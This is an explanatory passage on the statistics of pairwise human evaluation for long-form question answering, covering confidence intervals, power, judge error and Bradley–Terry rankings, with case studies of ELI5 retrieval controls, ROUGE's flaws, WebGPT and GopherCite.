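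*ASQA* gives one point for a win and half a point for a tie. In its human evaluation, each system took part in 45 comparisons, and two versions of a model scored 41.1% and 36.7% for overall impression. The gap is only two points out of 45, equal to the difference between four wins and four ties. The systems also faced a mixture of opponents, so these percentages are not head-to-head win rates.

### Confidence intervals

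A p-value does not show how large a preference might be. A 95% confidence interval does, and the simplest formula for a win rate w is

w ± 1.96 × √(w(1 − w)/n)

For a 57% win rate, the 95% confidence interval is 54–60% with 1,000 independent judgements, 51–63% with 300 and 47–67% with 100. If the 300 judgements are clustered and equivalent to only 167 independent ones, the interval is 49.5–64.5%. An interval that excludes 50% can still include both a barely noticeable preference and a fairly strong one.

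The simple formula breaks down for extreme results. If the human references win 20 out of 20 comparisons, it gives 100% plus or minus nothing. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends the Wilson interval instead:

[w + z²/2n ± z√(w(1 − w)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

For 20 out of 20, this gives a more sensible 84–100%.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue against normal approximations for evaluations with fewer than a few hundred data points, because they usually make the error bars too small. The choice of test can matter even when the win rate is near 50%. With 32 wins out of 50, the uncorrected normal approximation gives p = 0.048, while the exact binomial test gives p = 0.065. The exact test takes no longer on a computer, so there is little reason to use the approximation for small studies.

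### Ten tests at once

Comparing five sources in every possible pair takes ten tests. If no source were better than any other, each test would have up to a 5% chance of a false positive. Ten independent tests at that 5% rate would produce at least one false positive about 40% of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁰). The tests in the 2019 study were not independent, since each source appeared in four of them, but running ten tests still raises the chance of a false positive.

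The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, so with ten tests and a threshold of 0.05, each p-value would have to be below 0.005. A 57% win rate meets this stricter threshold with 1,000 independent votes, but not with 300.

Holm's method is less strict and gives the same protection. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/10, the next smallest with 0.05/9, and so on up to 0.05/1, stopping at the first failure. In the 2019 study, seven of the ten pairs had win rates of at least 85.5%, which would be significant after correction even with 33 comparisons each. If the other two pairs were also clearer than the 57% result, the p-value for that result would only have to be below 0.05. It would pass with 300 independent votes (p = 0.02) but fail with 300 clustered ones (p = 0.07), so correcting for clustering matters more here than correcting for ten tests.

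Ranking many systems involves far more comparisons. *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (2026) calculated a range of possible ranks for each of 45 models from public votes, with a correction that limits the chance of making even one false claim. The ranges matched the leaderboard's for about half of the models and were wider for the rest.

### How many judgements a study needs

Statistical power is the probability that a study detects a difference of a given size if it exists. Researchers often aim for 80%. Lee gives a formula for the number of independent judgements this takes, leaving out ties:

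n ≈ (z₁ + z₂)² / 4δ²

Here δ is the distance of the true win rate from 50%, z₁ is 1.96 for a two-tailed test at 0.05, and z₂ is 0.84 for 80% power and 1.28 for 90%. For 80% power, n is about 1.96/δ², so halving δ quadruples the number of judgements needed. At that power, a study needs about 780 judgements to detect a true win rate of 55%, 400 for 57% and a little over 190 for 60%.

Clustering multiplies these numbers by the design effect. To detect a 57% win rate with three judges per question and ρ = 0.4, a study needs about 720 votes on 240 questions, compared with 400 votes on 400 questions with one judge each.

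Card and colleagues recommend estimating power by simulation, which also works for designs that have no simple formula. The researcher assumes a true win rate, simulates thousands of studies, and counts how many give a significant result in the right direction. In their example, 65% of people prefer system B. A study with 100 people detects this preference more than 80% of the time, compared with only about 30% for a study with 25 people.

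Small studies also exaggerate the differences they find. With 25 people, at least 18 must prefer the same system for p to be below 0.05. Any significant result will therefore show a preference of at least 72%, even if the true rate is 65%. If researchers publish only their significant results, the literature will contain many inflated win rates.

Consider a study of 50 pairs, which is a common size for a human evaluation added to a paper about a new method. A system needs 33 wins for p to be below 0.05 (32 wins give 0.065, and 33 give 0.033). The chance of a significant result is then as follows:

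| True win rate | Chance of p below 0.05 with 50 pairs |
| --- | --- |
| 55% | 8% |
| 57% | 13% |
| 60% | 24% |
| 70% | 78% |

A study this small can reliably detect only a preference of about 70% or more, so it would probably have missed the difference between the two best models in the 2019 study.

In a study of this size, Li and colleagues had two experts compare answers from a base model with answers from versions trained by five methods, using 50 questions. The researchers' method had the highest win rates, 62% with one expert and 64% with the other. These are 31 and 32 wins, so neither result is significant alone. Together the experts gave the method 63 of 100 votes, and p is about 0.03 after allowing for the correlation of 0.37 between their votes. This is reasonable evidence that the method improved on the base model. The evidence that it beat the other methods is much weaker, because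 two of them had win rates of 56% with the first expert, only three wins fewer.

Such small samples are typical. Card and colleagues examined 117 comparisons from 41 papers at EMNLP 2019, a major language-processing conference. These used rating scales instead of pairwise choices, but 69% of the experiments had 100 items or fewer, and the most common design had three ratings per item. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of evaluation methods, also cites a median of 100 items. In a pairwise study, 100 questions with one vote each are enough to detect a true win rate of around 65%.

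Power calculations require a guess about the true win rate, and a small pilot study is a poor basis for one. Lee suggests a pilot of 30 to 100 judgements. In Lee's example, a pilot of 50 judgements gives a 56% win rate, which implies that the full study needs 731 judgements for 90% power. But the 95% interval for that pilot runs from about 42% to 70%. The full study would need over 6,500 judgements if the true rate is 52%, but only about 120 if it is 65%. It is safer to decide how large a preference would matter in practice and calculate the sample size from that. *The Human Evaluation Datasheet 1.0* (2021), a template for reporting human evaluations, asks researchers for the results of their power calculation and a link to the script.

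A non-significant result from a study with low power does not show that two systems are equally good. Lee makes the same point about public votes. Of 34 pairs of models with at least 200 decisive votes each, six had win rates within 10 points of 50%, and a typical pair of these would need about 500 votes for 90% power.

### Errors by judges

All these calculations concern what judges choose, which may not be what they would choose if they knew more. Suppose there is a fact about which answer is better, and judges sometimes get it wrong. If A has the better answer to a share q of the questions, and judges identify the better answer with probability r, A's expected win rate is

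qr + (1 − q)(1 − r) = 0.5 + (2r − 1)(q − 0.5)

If A is better on 70% of questions and judges are right 84% of the time, A wins 58.8% of comparisons through correct judgements and another 4.8% through incorrect ones, for a total of about 64%. Random errors therefore reduce A's margin above 50% from 20 percentage points to 13.6, so a study needs about 2.2 times as many judgements to detect it.

Adding more judges of the same kind makes the 64% estimate more precise but doesn't bring it closer to 70%. Taking a majority vote on each comparison does bring it closer. If three judges are each right 84% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right 93% of the time and A wins 67% of comparisons.

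Agreement between judges gives some idea of r. Two judges who are each right 84% of the time, with independent errors, agree on 73% of comparisons. By the same calculation, the 70% agreement that Boubdir and colleagues found would correspond to judges who are right about 82% of the time. This method doesn't work if judges make the same mistakes, because they will agree even when they are wrong.

Mistakes that judges share can reverse a result. Suppose system A is better on only 40% of questions, but its errors are hard to spot. Judges choose A 90% of the time when it is better and 60% of the time when it is worse. A then wins 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 72% of comparisons. Something similar could have happened in the 2019 study, where judges preferred the multi-task model even though its answers were less often accurate. A significance test cannot detect this problem, and a larger sample makes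 the wrong conclusion look more certain.

### The Bradley–Terry model

With more than two systems, researchers often want a single ranking instead of a table of win rates. The Bradley–Terry model gives each system a strength s, and says that the probability of A beating B is

P(A beats B) = s_A / (s_A + s_B)

Suppose three systems A, B and C have strengths of 9, 6 and 4. The model predicts that A beats B in 9/15 = 60% of comparisons, B beats C in 6/10 = 60%, and A beats C in 9/13 = 69%. Only the ratios matter, so strengths of 90, 60 and 40 would give the same predictions. The model describes five systems with four independent numbers instead of ten separate win rates, and it can predict the result for a pair that nobody has compared.

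The Elo ratings that Boubdir and colleagues used, which come from chess, have the same form:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

A system with rating R has a strength of 10^(R/400). A gap of 400 points means the stronger system should win ten times for each loss, or 91% of the time. A win rate of 57% corresponds to a gap of about 49 points. Elo ratings change after each comparison, so they depend on the order of the comparisons. Researchers usually fit a Bradley–Terry model to all the votes at once instead.

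Fitting the model means finding strengths that make each system's expected number of wins equal its actual number. Suppose judges compare each pair of systems 100 times, and A beats B 60 times, B beats C 60 times and A beats C 55 times. A then has 115 wins, B has 100 and C has 85. The fitted strengths are in the ratio 1.22 : 1 : 0.82, which gives predicted win rates of 55% for A over B, 55% for B over C and 60% for A over C.

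Each prediction is off by about five points. In the data, A's lead over C is the smallest, but the model must predict that it is the largest, because A is stronger than B and B is stronger than C. This property is called transitivity. With 100 comparisons per pair, a mismatch this large could be due to chance (p is about 0.08), so it would not justify rejecting the model.

Judges' combined preferences can badly violate transitivity even if each judge is consistent. Imagine that a third of judges care most about accuracy and rank the systems A, B, C. Another third want simple answers and rank them B, C, A, and the rest want detail and rank them C, A, B. Two thirds of judges then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. The Bradley–Terry model gives all three systems the same strength and predicts a 50% win rate for every pair, even though every judge prefers some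 systems to others. Researchers can catch such cases by comparing the model's predictions with the actual win rate for each pair.

Strengths also need confidence intervals, which researchers usually compute by resampling the votes. The overview *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes several recent methods for computing intervals for scores, win rates and ranks. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* says Chatbot Arena treats models with overlapping intervals as indistinguishable. This rule is too cautious. If two scores are independent and have equal standard errors, their 95% intervals overlap until the scores are 3.9 standard errors apart, but a direct test of the difference is already significant when they are 2.8 standard errors apart.

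Estimating a single strength for each system also hides differences between types of question. *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) lets the ranking vary with the prompt and calculates intervals for all the differences together. In the large set of human preferences it analysed, rankings changed substantially between types of prompt, and many apparent differences in rank were too uncertain to count as real.

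## Control experiments: random documents and human reference answers

A win rate measures which answers people prefer, but not why they prefer them. Krishna and colleagues used pairwise comparison to test whether the documents a system is meant to draw on are one reason. They built a system that led the public ELI5 leaderboard, then asked people to choose between the answers it wrote with those documents and the answers it wrote with random ones. People showed no clear preference.

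### The system and the leaderboard

The system searches Wikipedia for the seven paragraphs most relevant to a question. A language model with 486 million parameters then reads the paragraphs and the question and writes an answer. The model first learned to predict the next word in about 28,000 books published before 1919 and then trained on ELI5.

The KILT leaderboard ranks systems by a version of ROUGE-L that gives an answer zero if the system's top-ranked document isn't one that crowdworkers marked as evidence. Krishna and colleagues' system scored 2.4, and the best earlier entry scored 1.9. Scores are low because even the leading system ranked a correct document first only about one time in ten. The score does not measure whether the answer used the document, so a team could do well by combining documents from one program with answers from an unrelated one.

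The system's answers are long and fluent but tend to wander. Its answer about why boats are white starts with paint being cheap and easy to clean, and later includes the claim that being easy to spot is "a good thing if you're a pirate".

### Swapping the documents

To test whether the trained system used the Wikipedia paragraphs it retrieved, the researchers replaced them with random ones when it wrote its answers. *Progress and Challenges in Long-Form Open-Domain Question Answering* (Roy, 2021), a blog post by one of the three researchers, instead describes a model fine-tuned with random paragraphs. That would test whether the system could have managed without the retrieved paragraphs during training as well.

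Twenty volunteers, mostly computer science graduate students, compared the answers. They saw a question and two answers in random order, and said which answered the question better, which was more coherent and which was more factually correct, with ties allowed. They could use search engines, although the researchers suggested keeping to Wikipedia. The researchers asked volunteers with little time to concentrate on which answer was better. *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering* notes that only one person judged each pair, so agreement between volunteers could not be measured.

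The researchers tested the system at two settings. At the cautious setting, it picks each word from a short list of likely candidates, and at the varied setting the list is longer. They also compared its answers with the longest human reference answer to each question. The volunteers' choices of the better answer were as follows:

| Setting | Opponent | System preferred | Opponent preferred | Ties |
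| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cautious | Same system, random documents | 78 | 64 | 51 |
| Varied | Same system, random documents | 52 | 63 | 54 |
| Cautious | Longest reference answer | 29 | 138 | 36 |
| Varied | Longest reference answer | 49 | 203 | 31 |

The reference answers won easily at both settings, with more than 80% of the votes after dropping ties.

### Did the documents make no difference?

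Krishna and colleagues concluded that replacing retrieved documents with random ones had almost no effect on the quality of the answers. The votes are consistent with this but don't establish it. At the cautious setting, answers generated with retrieved documents won 78 of the 142 votes that weren't ties, or 55%. This isn't significantly different from 50% (p ≈ 0.28), but the 95% confidence interval runs from 47% to 63%, so the true preference for retrieved documents could be larger than the 57% preference between the two best models in the 2019 study. With 142 votes, the experiment had at least an 80% chance of detecting a preference only if the true win rate was about 62% or more.

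At the varied setting, answers generated with the retrieved documents won 45% of the votes (interval 36–54%). Across both settings, they won 130 of 257 votes, or 51% (interval 44–57%). If the retrieved documents have the same effect at both settings, a large benefit is unlikely, but a small one is still possible.

To show that two conditions are practically equal, researchers need to choose a range of preference rates that counts as equal, then collect enough votes for the whole 95% confidence interval to fit inside it. If the range is 45–55%, this takes at least 385 non-tied votes, even if they split evenly.

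Documents should help most with factual correctness, but this is the criterion with the least evidence. Answers generated with the retrieved documents won 10–2 with 9 ties at the cautious setting, and lost 23–29 with 30 ties at the varied one. The 10–2 result would be significant on its own (p = 0.04), but it is based on only 12 votes, excluding ties, and is one of several tests. Krishna and colleagues warned against drawing conclusions from comparisons with fewer than 50 judgements. The combined count is 33–31, which is compatible with anything from a moderate harm to a moderate benefit.

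The volunteers could detect some differences between answers from the same model. When they compared the system's two settings, they found the varied one more coherent by 79 votes to 42 (p ≈ 0.001). But incoherent writing is easy to notice, while recognising that a fact is right often takes knowledge of the subject. The votes are therefore better evidence that the documents didn't affect how well the answers read than that they didn't affect accuracy.

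### What the shared words add

The researchers also measured what percentage of the words in an answer appeared in the retrieved paragraphs. It was 52.3% when the system had read those paragraphs and 51.2% when it had read random ones. Since many of these words were common or came from the question, they repeated the count with only nouns, names and numbers that weren't in the question. The overlap was then 34.4% when the system had read the retrieved paragraphs and 31.7% when it hadn't. So most of the overlap occurs because the answer and the paragraphs are about the same topic, not because the system copied from them.

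ROUGE-L was also nearly the same, at 24.4 with retrieved documents and 24.2 with random ones. Random documents did slightly better (23.9 against 23.7) even on the 23% of questions for which the system had found a correct document, so poor search results don't fully explain the similarity.

The word counts cover many more answers than the votes do, and they test whether the system used the documents at all, while the votes test whether the documents improved the answers. Together they are good evidence that this system mostly ignored its documents. They can't rule out a small benefit, because a single fact taken from a document can correct an answer while hardly changing the word count.

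Mahapatra, Blagojevic and colleagues (2021), in *New Methods & Metrics for LFQA tasks*, reached a similar conclusion about another ELI5 model, whose answers stayed the same whichever documents it received. They considered their experiments preliminary.

Larger models not trained specifically on ELI5 behave differently. In *Understanding Retrieval Augmentation for Long-Form Question Answering*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5 271 ELI5 questions with various sets of documents. An automatic check estimated that a set of relevant web documents supported 74% of the sentences in its answers when GPT-3.5 was given those documents, but 34% when it was given random documents or none. The researchers suggested that the 2021 system relied on memory because the documents in its training were rarely relevant and because many test questions resembled training questions. Their result shows that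 GPT-3.5 used the documents, but not whether this improved its answers, because they did not ask people which answers they preferred.

Random documents can also be a misleading control for newer models. Yeh and Li (2026), in *How Retrieved Context Shapes Internal Representations in RAG*, tested Google's Gemma 3 27B on trivia questions that it could answer without any documents. When given a random document, it declined to answer 98% of the time. The base version, which had not been trained to follow instructions, still answered 89% correctly. Judges would presumably prefer almost any answer to a refusal, so answers written with retrieved documents could win the comparison even if the documents added nothing the model didn't know.

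A third condition with no documents would show this. *CUE-R* (2026) included one when it tested the model Qwen-3 8B on 200 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset with short answers. Correctness fell from 58% with documents to 22% without them.

### Why ROUGE ranked the system above people

Volunteers preferred the longest reference answer to the system's by more than four to one, but ROUGE-L put them the other way round. Krishna and colleagues calculated these scores on the validation questions:

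| Answer | ROUGE-L |
| --- | --- |
| Their system | 24.4 |
| Longest reference answer | 21.2 |
| The question, copied five times | 20.0 |
| BART + DPR, an earlier leaderboard entry | 18.5 |
| Answer to a random training question | 16.2 |
| RAG, an earlier leaderboard entry | 16.1 |

Copying the question five times scored higher on ROUGE-L than two real systems, even though it answers nothing. The question contains the main words of the topic, which any relevant answer is likely to use. Repeating it also gets around ROUGE-L's sensitivity to word order. If the question is "What causes traffic?" and a reference mentions "traffic" before "causes", a single copy can match only one of the two words, but two copies can match both, with "traffic" from the first and "causes" from the second.

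Longer answers also score higher. The system's answers averaged 187 tokens (words or parts of words). Cutting them to the first half lowered the score from 24.4 to 23.4, and keeping only the first tenth lowered it to 17.4. Repeating that first tenth to the original length raised the score only to 18.2, so extra text has to contain some new words to raise the score much.

The reference answers were at a disadvantage because the researchers scored each one against the other Reddit answers to the same question. People who post on Reddit can read the existing answers and may try to add something different. Their answers then score lower because they repeat less of what the others said.

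For one question, about protecting electronics from solar flares, the human answer scored 18.6 and the system's answer from retrieved documents scored 19.0. The system's answer from random documents scored 24.8, although it kept repeating that protection is expensive. Even an answer to an unrelated question, about fast lanes and slow lanes, scored 19.4.

### Questions the system had seen before

Fan and colleagues used word matching to keep similar questions apart, but this method misses paraphrases with different wording. To see how many remained, Krishna and colleagues took 300 validation questions and found the seven most similar training questions for each. Three crowdworkers labelled each pair as a paraphrase, a different question on a similar topic, or neither, and the researchers checked the labels.

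They found that 81% of the validation questions had at least one paraphrase in the training set, and all of them had at least one question there on a similar topic. The exact percentage is uncertain because agreement between crowdworkers was modest (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.29). An automatic classifier found paraphrases for only 46% of the same questions, but it often missed those with very different wording. Mahapatra and colleagues confirmed substantial overlap, though less than the 2021 paper reported.

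The overlap matters for human comparisons because a system may have memorised what a Reddit user wrote in reply to nearly the same question. Judges who like its answer are then partly judging that user's work, and the win rate may not hold for new questions. The overlap strengthens the conclusion from the comparison with reference answers, because the system lost badly despite this advantage.

Overlap could also hide a benefit from retrieved documents. Suppose documents make no difference on the 81% of questions with a paraphrase in the training set, but on the other 19% people prefer the answer with retrieved documents 75% of the time. The overall win rate would be

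0.81 × 50% + 0.19 × 75% = 55%

which happens to be the result at the cautious setting. The documents would be very useful for new questions, but an experiment with 142 votes would probably find nothing. Separate win rates for repeated and new questions could settle this. Krishna and colleagues reported only automatic scores separately, and ROUGE-L was about the same for both groups (24.3 for repeated questions and 24.8 for the rest).

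### What the volunteers said

In interviews afterwards, volunteers said they often didn't know the subjects of the questions, which made it hard to tell whether an answer was correct. Although they could look things up, they thought experts would be better judges of facts.

The volunteers also struggled with the length of the answers. They spent an average of two minutes on each pair, and many pairs required concentration, especially when part of an answer was correct and the rest repeated or contradicted itself. When they compared the system's answers with the reference answers, both were often fluent and similar in style, but one eventually went off topic. A judge who skimmed the opening sentences could easily have missed the difference. The volunteers made about 1,000 comparisons in all, an average of 50 each, so fatigue may have added to the problem.

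The paper's abstract calls human evaluation "unreliable" for this task. The interviews give good reasons to worry, but the study did not measure reliability, which would have required several people to judge the same pairs. The volunteers had no trouble detecting large differences. At the cautious setting, they judged the reference answer more factually correct and sensible by 65 votes to 2, with 19 ties. It is much less clear whether they could have detected a small difference in accuracy.

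### A win rate depends on the opponent

Krishna and colleagues cautioned that their results were only relative, because volunteers had found both answers very good in some pairs and both very poor in others. Only the heavy losses to the reference answers show that the 78–64 vote between retrieved and random documents was not a comparison of two excellent systems. A study could also distinguish these cases by offering judges "both good" and "both bad" instead of a single option for ties.

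Comparison with human reference answers gives a rough sense of how good a model's answers are, but the references vary in quality, and papers don't always use the same ones. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) reported that people preferred its best model's answers to ELI5's reference answers 69% of the time, compared with 23% for the system of Krishna and colleagues. (Both figures count a tie as half a win.) The later model was surely better, but the size of the gap is hard to interpret because *WebGPT* used the highest-voted Reddit answer as the reference instead of the longest one, and its judges and instructions were different. Its model's win rate was also only 56% against answers people wrote for the study using a web browser.

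### Proposed remedies

Krishna and colleagues recommended that researchers run a control with random documents and measure whether answers draw on the retrieved ones. A recent alternative, used in *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues, 2026), is to have models return an answer with the numbers of the lines that support it, and to give full credit only if both are right. This catches lucky guesses, but a model could still answer from memory and find a supporting line afterwards. Replacing the retrieved documents with random ones is a more direct test of whether the answer depends on them.

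To reduce overlap, the researchers suggested finding paraphrases automatically and having people confirm them, or keeping whole topics out of the training set. They advised dividing the full collection again, because removing repeated questions from the existing validation and test sets would leave few. A smaller dataset from 2021 follows the suggestion about topics. According to Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for ELI5-Category*, it has 91,772 training questions, while all the validation questions are about culture and all the test questions are about engineering. It also has a separate set of 2,375 questions that Reddit had tagged as reposts, which can be used to check whether a system does better on repeated questions. However, a win rate on engineering questions may not apply to other subjects.

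They proposed automatic metrics that judge answers sentence by sentence, with penalties for repetition and for being too short, or that check facts. They still thought human evaluation was necessary, but wanted simpler tasks. One option was to reveal an answer a sentence at a time and count how many sentences pass as human writing. This is easier than comparing two long answers, but it measures how convincing the style is rather than accuracy. Another was to have people use a system for a real purpose.

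Breaking an answer into smaller pieces is a promising way to simplify the task. *LongEval* (2023) tested this with judges who assessed whether long summaries were faithful to their sources. When judges assessed small units such as clauses, the standard deviation between their scores fell from 18.5 to 6.8. Judging only half of the units would reduce the work and gave similar results to judging all of them (a rank correlation of 0.89). But these judges could check each clause against a source text, which a volunteer judging an ELI5 answer would have to find.

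## Comparisons in which judges could check sources

The volunteers in the 2021 study had to find their own evidence about an answer's accuracy, and often didn't know the subject well enough to do so. Nakano and colleagues at OpenAI instead had their model, WebGPT, supply the evidence by attaching quotations from web pages to its answers. Judges decided whether the quotations supported the answer's claims, which is much easier than researching whether the claims are true.

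### How WebGPT answers a question

WebGPT is a version of the language model GPT-3 trained to use a text-only web browser. It can search with Bing, follow links, scroll through a page and quote a passage. The browser saves each quotation as a reference, with the page's title and domain. When the model stops browsing, it writes an answer from the question and these references. To stop it copying existing answers, the researchers removed Reddit and Quora from the search results and blocked pages that shared ten consecutive words with the question or the Reddit answer.

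The training data consisted of about 6,000 demonstrations, in which contractors answered questions using the same browser, and about 21,500 comparisons, in which they chose between two answers. More than 90% of the questions in each set came from ELI5. The researchers used the comparisons to train a reward model, which scores an answer by how likely people are to prefer it. In the main tests, the largest version of WebGPT generated 64 answers to each question, and the researchers used the one with the highest score.

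### The comparison procedure

Judges compared two answers in seven steps:

1. Read the question, and flag it if it makes no sense or is unsuitable.
2. Read the first answer and its references.
3. Rate how trustworthy the references are.
4. Mark how well supported each claim in the answer is, and how relevant it is to the question.
5. Do the same for the second answer.
6. Compare the answers on unsupported information, irrelevant information, the usefulness of what they say, and coherence.
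7. Weigh everything up and say which answer is more useful overall.

In the last two steps, judges gave their ratings on a five-point scale: "A much better", "A better", "Equally good", "B better" and "B much better".

A claim counted as supported if a reliable reference backed it up or if it was common knowledge. The final rating was a matter of judgement, but the instructions listed the criteria in rough order of priority:

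1. whether the answer contains unsupported information
2. whether it answers the core question
3. whether it adds other helpful information
4. how coherent it is, and whether it has citation errors
5. how much irrelevant information it contains (though this could matter more in extreme cases)

With a ranked list of criteria, judges know which answer to prefer when one is more accurate and the other more relevant. The 2019 instructions did not specify this.

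Judges didn't always complete the whole procedure. For most of the project, the researchers required every step in only 10% of comparisons, and in the rest judges could skip everything except the final rating. Towards the end, the researchers also required ratings for unsupported information and coherence. A judge may therefore have given a final rating without checking each claim against its reference.

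Even so, a comparison took ten minutes on average, compared with two minutes for the volunteers in 2021. At that rate, all 21,500 comparisons took about 3,600 hours. The reward model learned only from the final rating, with "better" and "much better" merged. Nakano and colleagues also tried using the other ratings, but this did not significantly improve the model's predictions. They released 19,578 of the comparisons, and other researchers later analysed the reasons some judges wrote down.

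### How often judges agreed

The 56 contractors were mostly graduates. They had to pass a paid trial and were then paid by the hour rather than per task, which removed one incentive to rush. The five most active provided about half of the data, so the reward model may have learned the tastes of a few people.

To measure agreement, the researchers completed about 100 comparisons themselves and gave the same ones to every contractor. Contractors agreed with each other 73% of the time and with the researchers 74% of the time. These figures count it as half an agreement when one person called a tie and the other preferred an answer. If there were no ties and each side won equally often, 73% would correspond to a Fleiss' kappa of 0.46.

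The two rates are close, which suggests that the contractors didn't share a preference that the researchers lacked, such as a liking for long answers. If they had, they would have agreed more often with each other than with the researchers. The disagreements probably came from close calls and individual differences. But the rates can't rule out mistakes that everyone made, such as trusting the same misleading quotation.

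Nakano and colleagues argue that references also reduce noise, because it is easier to define a clear procedure for checking whether a claim is supported than whether it is true. This is plausible, but they gave no agreement rate for judges without references, and the 73% agreement with references is not much higher than the 70% that Boubdir and colleagues found for ordinary model outputs.

### Two tests against human answers

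Nakano and colleagues compared WebGPT with two kinds of human answer to ELI5 questions, and counted ties as half a win in both tests.

The first test compared WebGPT's answers with answers that the demonstrators had written using the browser. Both sets of answers included references, and judges followed the detailed procedure. They preferred WebGPT's answers 56% of the time. It takes about 270 independent judgements for a 56% win rate to differ significantly from 50%, but even a tie would mean that the model did about as well as the people it had learned from. Those people were contractors who spent about 15 minutes on each question, not experts in its subject.

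Much of WebGPT's success came from using a reward model to choose among 64 attempts. Judges preferred the chosen answers to single answers from the same model 68% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the odds of a single answer beating a demonstrator's are (56/44) / (68/32) = 0.6, a win rate of about 37%, so WebGPT would probably have lost to the demonstrators without the reward model.

The second test used the highest-voted Reddit answers, and WebGPT won 69% of the time. Reddit answers don't usually have citations, so the researchers removed all citations and references from the model's answers. They also worried that their detailed criteria might not match what real users want. They therefore hired new contractors, who had never seen those criteria, and asked them to compare the answers on only three points:

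- **Accuracy:** which answer is more factually accurate?
- **Coherence:** which is easier to follow?
- **Usefulness overall:** which would be more helpful to the person who asked?

These judges were instructed to look up any claim that wasn't obvious to them, but not to open links in the answers. Because the references had been removed, the judges had to do the research that WebGPT was designed to make unnecessary.

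### Which test is more informative?

Nakano and colleagues considered the comparison with demonstrators more meaningful, for four reasons.

One concern was fact-checking, because it often takes expertise to tell whether an answer without references is accurate, even with a search engine. Another was objectivity, because minimal instructions make it harder to know what criteria judges are using. A 69% preference could reflect accuracy, clarity or a friendly tone.

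Their third reason was blinding, or keeping judges from knowing where each answer came from. A judge who recognises a machine's answer may favour it or mark it down for that reason alone. Removing the citations hid the most obvious clue, but WebGPT's style still differed from that of a Reddit post. Some Reddit answers also contained links, and judges who weren't allowed to follow them may have thought less of those answers. Demonstrators and WebGPT wrote in similar styles, so judges had fewer clues to tell them apart. Researchers can check blinding directly by asking judges to guess which answer a machine wrote. If judges are right about half the time, the blinding worked.

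The last reason was that people go to ELI5 for original, simple explanations, and the researchers did not want to judge answers on those qualities. Many questions also attract only a few low-effort replies, and beating such a reply is little evidence of a model's quality. For example, one question in the paper, picked at random from the test set, asks why people decided that certain words were "bad". WebGPT explains that such words tend to concern bodily functions, insults and strong emotions, while the Reddit answer recommends a podcast about swearing.

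These are good reasons, but the first test also has a weakness. The reward model was trained on comparisons by judges who followed the same detailed procedure, and it then selected from 64 drafts the answer that such judges were likely to prefer. The human demonstrators had no similar way to screen drafts. This problem affects the second test less because its judges were new and had different instructions, so the 69% result is some evidence that WebGPT's answers appealed to people outside the project.

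### GopherCite

A few months later, DeepMind described a similar system in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022). GopherCite, a model with 280 billion parameters, answers a question and adds a quotation from a page found through Google. The software can force the quotation to match the source word for word, so judges don't have to worry that the quotation is invented.

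In most of the study, judges decided whether each response was "plausible" and whether it was "supported" before choosing between them. A response was plausible if it was a reasonable reply in a conversation, and supported if the quotation was enough to convince the judge that the whole answer was true. Judges could use only what was on the screen. On a selection of ELI5 questions, they found 67% of the best model's answers both plausible and supported.

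Menick and colleagues also compared GopherCite's answers with Reddit's. WebGPT's developers had removed citations to make the two sides look alike, but Menick and colleagues instead chose Reddit answers that had citations. They kept a question only if its highest-voted answer contained a link, had not been edited and was between 316 and 1,313 characters long, a range based on the length of the model's responses. They formatted the links in both sets of answers the same way. They also merged each GopherCite answer with its quotation, using one of several templates chosen at random, to make it look more like a Reddit post.

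Judges preferred GopherCite's answers to the Reddit answers 42.9% of the time, with ties counted as half a win. With 121 questions, the 95% confidence interval is about 34–52%. GopherCite's answers were probably somewhat worse than the Reddit answers, but they may have been just as good.

Every answer in this test cited a source, but judges were instructed not to visit the cited pages. They could consider how reliable a page seemed from its title or address. They were also told that convincing answers were better. Being convincing is a different standard from being supported, and a confident answer with a respectable-looking link could meet it without being right.

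Judges often chose an answer for its structure instead of its content. One wrote that it was sometimes hard to decide when both answers gave much the same information in different words. GopherCite's claims were shorter on average than the Reddit answers, because the length limits applied to the claim and quotation together.

### Three win rates against Reddit

Three systems had now faced Reddit answers, with very different results:

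| | The 2021 system | WebGPT | GopherCite |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Win rate | 23% | 69% | 42.9% |
| Reddit answer | Longest | Highest-voted | Highest-voted, with a link and of medium length |
| Judges | Volunteers, mostly computer science graduate students | Newly hired contractors | Crowdworkers with a degree |
| Searching online | Allowed | Encouraged | Forbidden |
| Citations | None in the system's answers | Removed from the model's answers | Shown in both answers |

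Menick and colleagues warn that their preference figures are not comparable with WebGPT's, because the questions, judges and evaluation protocol all differed. This table therefore does not show that WebGPT was better than GopherCite. Menick and colleagues add that requiring a link selects clearer questions, which should help the model, but also better Reddit answers, which should hurt it.

How much could the choice of Reddit answers matter? Suppose a system wins 43% of comparisons with careful Reddit answers and 90% of comparisons with careless ones. If 55% of the answers are careless, its overall win rate is

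0.45 × 43% + 0.55 × 90% = 69%

so the same system could produce both figures. But 55% is a lot of careless answers, given that Fan and colleagues found nearly all of their sample of reference answers adequate. The selection of questions probably explains part of the gap between WebGPT and GopherCite, with the rest due to the judges, the instructions and the models themselves.

GopherCite's figure also comes from the majority verdicts of up to six judges per pair, and majority verdicts tend to give a win rate further from 50% than individual votes would.

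A system's win rate also depends on whether it has to answer every question, as GopherCite did in this test. When Menick and colleagues let it decline the 30% of ELI5 questions on which its answers had the lowest reward-model scores, the share of its answers that were plausible and supported rose from 67% to more than 80%. Its win rate would probably have risen too.

Of the three results, only the 2021 system's is easy to interpret. It lost to the Reddit answers so badly that no reasonable change of judges or questions would have closed the gap. To compare WebGPT with GopherCite, researchers would have had to show the same judges both systems' answers to the same questions.

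### Supported claims can be false

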